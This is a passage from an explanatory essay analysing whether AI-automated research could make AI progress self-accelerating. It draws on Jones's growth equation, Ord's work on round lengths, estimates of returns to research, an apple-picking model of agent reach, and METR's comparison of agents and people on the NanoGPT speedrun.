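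Some evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). As The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on the company's own version of the Capabilities Index. METR's uncertainty range was 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause and attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. So capability growth can speed up without a matching change in the growth of training computation. But training computation was still growing, and outsiders can't check how much of the improvement would remain if that growth stopped, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

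## Whether better AI gets harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding it

If Anthropic's models have improved faster because AI now does part of the research, the speed-up could reinforce itself, since each improvement adds to the effort behind the next. But each improvement may also be harder to find than the last. If the difficulty rises faster than the effort, the gains shrink over time. Economists describe this with a standard equation, first used for technology in general, that treats research as a search that gets harder as it succeeds. The equation doesn't explain why the search gets harder.

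### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones proposed the equation in 1995:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology and $L$ is the amount of research labour. In recent work on AI, $A$ usually stands for the efficiency of algorithms, so when $A$ doubles, a developer needs half as much computation for the same result. The constant $\delta$ sets the overall pace. The exponent $\lambda$, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers getting in each other's way. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by $A$ gives a growth rate of $\delta L^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$, so if $\beta$ is 0.7 and $L$ stays the same, the growth rate falls by 38% each time $A$ doubles.

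With a fixed number of researchers, any $\beta$ above zero therefore rules out even steady exponential growth. AI changes this, because a more efficient AI means more AI researchers on the same chips. Ord goes through the consequences in an August 2026 paper for Forethought. If $C$ is the computation available for running AI researchers, then $L = CA$, and the equation becomes

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

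Suppose $C$ stays fixed, so all growth comes from better algorithms. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.7$, the power of $A$ is 0.8, and $A$ grows like $t^5$. (The slope of $t^5$ is $5t^4$, and $t^4$ is $A^{0.8}$.) If $\lambda$ equals $\beta$, the power is 1 and growth is exponential. If $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, $A$ becomes infinite at a finite date (a vertical asymptote).

Each case in the table starts at $A = 1$ with a growth rate of 100% a year, compounded continuously. In the last row, difficulty rises exponentially, so yearly progress is proportional to $e^{-A}$.

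| Case | After 1 year | 2 years | 4 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = \lambda + 0.2$ | 2.5 | 5.4 | 19 | 243 |
| $\beta = \lambda$ | 2.7 | 7.4 | 55 | about 22,000 |
| $\beta = \lambda - 0.2$ | 3.1 | 12.9 | 3,125 | infinite at year 5 |
| Exponential difficulty | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 3.4 |

The first three cases are hard to tell apart after one year, but after four years the third is about 165 times as far along as the first. In the last row, $A$ grows only with the logarithm of time, and adding AI labour hardly helps because $e^{A}$ soon outgrows any power of $A$.

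Naam's exponent $p$ equals $\beta$ when $\lambda$ is 1 and designers build on existing work, so his guess of $p = 2$ again gives linear growth.

Ord points out that this equation describes a growing number of equally clever workers, which isn't strictly an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent.

### How short a round can get

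The equation assumes that every improvement immediately helps to find the next one. In practice, someone has to design, train and test a new system before it can do any research. Ord shows that this delay greatly affects the asymptote.

If $dA/dt = A^2$ and $A$ starts at 1, $A$ reaches infinity after exactly one year. If AI instead improves in one-year rounds that each add $A^2$, then $A$ is 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 after the first five rounds. This growth is still very fast, but $A$ remains finite after any number of years.

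Ord proves that growth in rounds has an asymptote exactly when the lengths of its infinitely many rounds add up to a finite time and the gains add up to infinity. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, take two years altogether. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, don't shorten fast enough, because their total grows without limit. If the rounds shorten fast enough, even a constant gain of 1 per round produces an asymptote.

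Solomonoff gave an early example in 1985. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on, until speed becomes infinite after four years. If each doubling has to take at least a month, perhaps because a factory has to make the new chips, speed always stays finite. But the first five doublings still take just under four years, and after that speed doubles every month, growing about 4,000-fold a year, which most people would still call an explosion.

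Ord thinks such minimum times are very likely. An AI can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but improving pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-printing technology could take decades. The quickest loops improve only a small part of what makes an AI a better researcher, so they will probably stop producing gains soon. He expects growth to speed up while rounds are getting shorter, settle into a faster exponential once rounds can't get any shorter, and then level off as AI approaches some limit on its ability.

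Training time limits growth in a different way from computational hardness. A three-month training run takes three months even if the idea behind it was easy to find. Growth can also be dangerous without approaching infinity in a finite time. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times faster and nothing else changed, each year would bring a decade of progress.

### Estimates of the returns

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) defines the returns to research as the number of times efficiency doubles when research inputs double. The returns are 1 if efficiency doubles and 2 if it quadruples. In Jones's equation they are $\lambda/\beta$. Doubling the labour speeds up growth until $A$ has risen by a factor of $2^{\lambda/\beta}$, when the added difficulty cancels out the extra labour. If the returns are above 1, growth with fixed computation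 has a vertical asymptote in the continuous model.

In 2020 Nicholas Bloom and colleagues published the best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find. They estimated that keeping up the regular doubling of chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The number of researchers therefore doubled a little over four times while density doubled about 20 times, a return of nearly 5 doublings of density per doubling of researchers. So ideas can get harder to find while returns stay far above 1.

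This also helps to explain why Intel's feedback loop, which Naam cites, didn't run away. Denser chips helped engineers but didn't serve as additional engineers. Without the step $L = CA$, even returns of 5 don't produce an explosion.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) and Eth and Davidson (2025) both estimate that progress in software and AI algorithms wouldn't accelerate without additional feedback, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). Their estimates therefore put $\beta$ above zero. Eth and Davidson's report for Forethought, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, examines whether AI systems that do the research themselves could supply that feedback on a fixed stock of hardware. The answer depends on $\lambda$ as well as $\beta$.

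We can estimate the returns by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. This works while efficiency grows at a steady rate, because $L^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$ must then stay constant. Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. They assume that research effort also triples, because the number of staff at the leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year and the world's supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Dividing the two equal growth rates gives returns of 1.

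That is right on the border, but other estimates of algorithmic progress give much lower or higher results. An estimate of 2.5-fold growth a year for pretraining the largest models implies returns of about 0.8. A February 2026 estimate of tenfold growth a year, which covers the entire process of building a model, implies about 2.1 if research effort still triples. These estimates may also count gains that came from better data, or that appear only in larger models, as algorithmic progress.

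### A threshold for one more point

People still do much of AI research, so we also need to know how much a better AI adds to the total effort. Cunningham and colleagues multiply together the returns to research, the rise in research effort per point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, and the rise in the index when algorithms become more efficient. They call the acceleration self-sustaining if the product is above 1, because growth then speeds up even if staff, chips and other outside inputs stay fixed.

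For the third quantity, Epoch AI's data imply that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With returns of 1, a lasting 15% increase in research effort eventually makes algorithms about 15% more efficient, which adds roughly one point. So if each point raises research effort by more than about 15%, it leads to more than one further point.

Most evidence on how much each point adds comes from people's estimates of their own productivity. Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that Anthropic released alongside its first coding agent in February 2025. If AI gave researchers no benefit at the start of that period, a fourfold gain means that productivity rose 9% with each point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR's survey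 of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which gives 2 to 4% per point.

They conclude that the feedback is below the threshold but seems to be getting stronger. However, the threshold depends on the estimate of algorithmic progress. The table changes that estimate and keeps their other assumptions.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Returns to research | Threshold per index point |
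|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

With tenfold growth, 9% would be above the threshold but 4% wouldn't. Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, another of the paper's economists, call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR. They say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

Feedback below the threshold can still speed up progress considerably. If each point raises research effort by 9%, it eventually leads to a little under 0.6 of another point, and an initial point grows to about 2.3 points in total. With productivity gains of 2 times instead of 4, the total is about 1.4. METR estimated in October 2026 that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, which is between these two totals. The comparison is rough, because the gains take time to accumulate, but it shows that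 a near-doubling of the pace doesn't require a self-sustaining acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating the effect from budgets. If a company spends its money sensibly, buying 10% more of an input that takes up 20% of research spending should raise total output by about 2%. Older data suggest that one more index point is worth about as much as running 16 to 35% more AI. To reach the 15% threshold, running AI would have to take up at least half of research spending if the figure is 35%, and slightly more than the entire budget if it is 16%. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the actual share. OpenAI has reported that the share of its research computation going to internal coding inference (running AI to write code) grew 100-fold in six months, but the current share can't be worked out from that growth alone.

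### Experiments, chips and revenue

AI researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Epoch AI estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 went to experiments and the rest to final training runs. If every idea takes a fixed amount of computation to test, researchers with a fixed stock of chips can test only so many ideas a month, and more AI labour helps only by choosing better ideas to test. If researchers can replace some experiments with careful thought, they can evaluate more ideas with the same chips. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far labour can substitute for experiments, but their results were inconclusive.

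Better algorithms may also need larger training runs to be useful. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated that pretraining algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. In the extreme case, new algorithms would stop helping if training computation stopped growing. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected to train large models. If computation stayed fixed, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that don't need more of it.

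AI may also be able to improve only part of the process. Suppose two steps each account for half the cost of training, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts that step's cost to zero, training becomes only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt, because progress speeds up while AI is improving that step and then slows again.

They also distinguish the abilities needed to improve algorithms from those that matter more widely. An acceleration could be mostly limited to tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making code faster. That would fit Naam's objection that AI does much worse on real research tasks than on METR's tests.

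Income from AI works in the opposite direction. A more capable AI brings in more revenue or investment, which lets its developer buy more chips and data. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues modelled combinations of such feedback loops in 2026. In Cunningham and colleagues' version, the strengths of the loops add up. If the loop through algorithms has a strength of 0.6 and the loops through revenue have 0.5, they are self-sustaining only in combination. The loops through revenue would probably be slower, since building a data centre takes much longer than installing a better algorithm.

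### Fruit within an agent's reach

The analysis so far has assumed that $A$ is a single number and that AI and human researchers are interchangeable. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) drops both assumptions and represents possible improvements as apples on a tree. People can reach every apple, while a cheap robot picks faster but can reach only the low ones.

Suppose AI agents can find 30% of the possible improvements, and find those ten times as quickly per dollar as people do. The table shows the share of all possible improvements that agents and people would each find alone. One unit of spending is the amount people need to find 63% of them.

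| Spending | Found by agents alone | Found by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 26% | 18% |
| 0.35 | 29% | 30% |
| 1 | 30% | 63% |

The agents do better than people on small budgets, but then they run out of improvements they can find. Running a second copy doesn't help much, because it can find only the same improvements. With these numbers, the best plan is to spend the first 0.135 units of the budget on agents and the rest on people. A new generation of agents that can find harder improvements brings another jump, after which progress returns to the human pace.

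Some results from agents fit this picture. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent spend about two days improving a small language model's training. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 useful ones, mostly adjustments to settings. Together, they cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by roughly 11%. Cunningham and Shetty's estimates of how far agents could advance a well-studied problem in early 2026 range from about a week of professional work to about a month.

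The jumps can still build on each other, because improvements to AI training also extend the next agent's reach. Suppose 10 centimetres of extra reach yields enough apples to add 8 centimetres for the next generation. If later gains shrink at the same rate, they are 6.4 and then 5.1 centimetres, and the total approaches 50. If the apples are dense enough for the second gain to be 12 centimetres, the gains grow instead, but only until the agents reach a part of the tree with fewer apples. Progress could therefore slow down for several generations and then accelerate, or accelerate and then stall.

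If this is right, an estimate of $\beta$ from human research can't be applied directly to agents. Two algorithms may be equally efficient even though one has all its easy improvements left and the other has none. The model omits both experiments and collaboration between people and agents, and Cunningham and Shetty describe the self-improving version as only a proof of concept.

### The NanoGPT record

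METR (2026) used a public competition to compare people and agents on the same problem. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers try to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight graphics processors. Between May 2024 and April 2026, the volunteers set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each record. METR estimated that each 1% speed-up took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed. The figure is very uncertain, partly because the AI model's estimates agreed only weakly with what contributors remembered.

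The effort needed for a 1% improvement stayed about the same while training time fell from around 3 minutes to 1.5. Doubling the speed therefore multiplied that effort by $2^{\beta} \approx 1$, so $\beta$ was close to zero over that range. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. One contributor's tools and intuition improved with experience, which may have hidden some of the growing difficulty.

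Earlier in the competition, a 1% improvement cost about $200, so the cost rose about twelvefold over the full period. But most of the early gains came from techniques that other people had already developed, and the $200 doesn't include the cost of developing them. Whether ideas seem to get harder to find therefore depends on how much of the work behind them we count.

METR then ran six AI models on the problem, starting from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds and spending up to $10,000 per run, including the cost of experiments. Repeated checks showed that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster. At the rate METR estimated for people, $10,000 would have made it about 4% faster.

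METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and people achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The horizon was about $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. These figures fall to $120 and $160 if a 1% gain costs people $1,000, and rise to $14,400 and $9,400 if it costs $10,000. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's, and described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

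This is good evidence that those agents, working alone, weren't about to transform work on that problem. It may understate their ability, because METR's setup ran experiments wastefully and agents had already contributed to some earlier records. It also doesn't measure how much agents help people, which the productivity surveys try to measure. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric…* notes that METR didn't test models released since, including Claude Opus 5, which did far better than Opus 4.8 on unfamiliar puzzles.

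### Why no hardness theorem fixes $\beta$

The exponent $\beta$ describes how the effort needed for another 1% gain rises with $A$, while a hardness theorem describes how the number of steps needed to solve a formal problem rises with its size $n$. To derive $\beta$ from a hardness theorem, we would have to know how $n$ rises with $A$, and complexity theory has no results on that.

Suppose that $\lambda = 1$, AI labour grows in proportion to $A$, and each 1% gain in $A$ requires a search of size $n$ that takes $2^n$ steps. If $n$ increases by one each time $A$ doubles, the number of steps grows in proportion to $A$. Then $\beta = 1$ and $A$ grows exponentially, even though each search is exponentially hard. If $n$ increases by one only with every second doubling, the number of steps grows with $\sqrt{A}$, so $\beta = 0.5$ and $A$ goes to infinity in finite time. But if $n$ is proportional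 to $A$, even a polynomial search of $n^3$ steps gives $\beta = 3$, and $A$ grows only with the square root of time.

| Steps per search | $n$ rises by one per doubling of $A$ | $n$ is proportional to $A$ |
|---|---|---|
| $n^3$ | vertical asymptote | $A$ grows like $\sqrt{t}$ |
| $2^n$ | exponential growth | $A$ grows roughly like $\log t$ |

Growth can therefore be fast when the search is exponentially hard and slow when it is polynomial. Researchers can also switch to a different architecture, collect better data or borrow a method from another field instead of solving ever larger instances of one problem, and each of these moves can change how much effort the next gain takes. On the NanoGPT speedrun, the effort needed for a 1% gain rose about twelvefold when borrowed ideas became scarce, then stayed roughly level while speed doubled.
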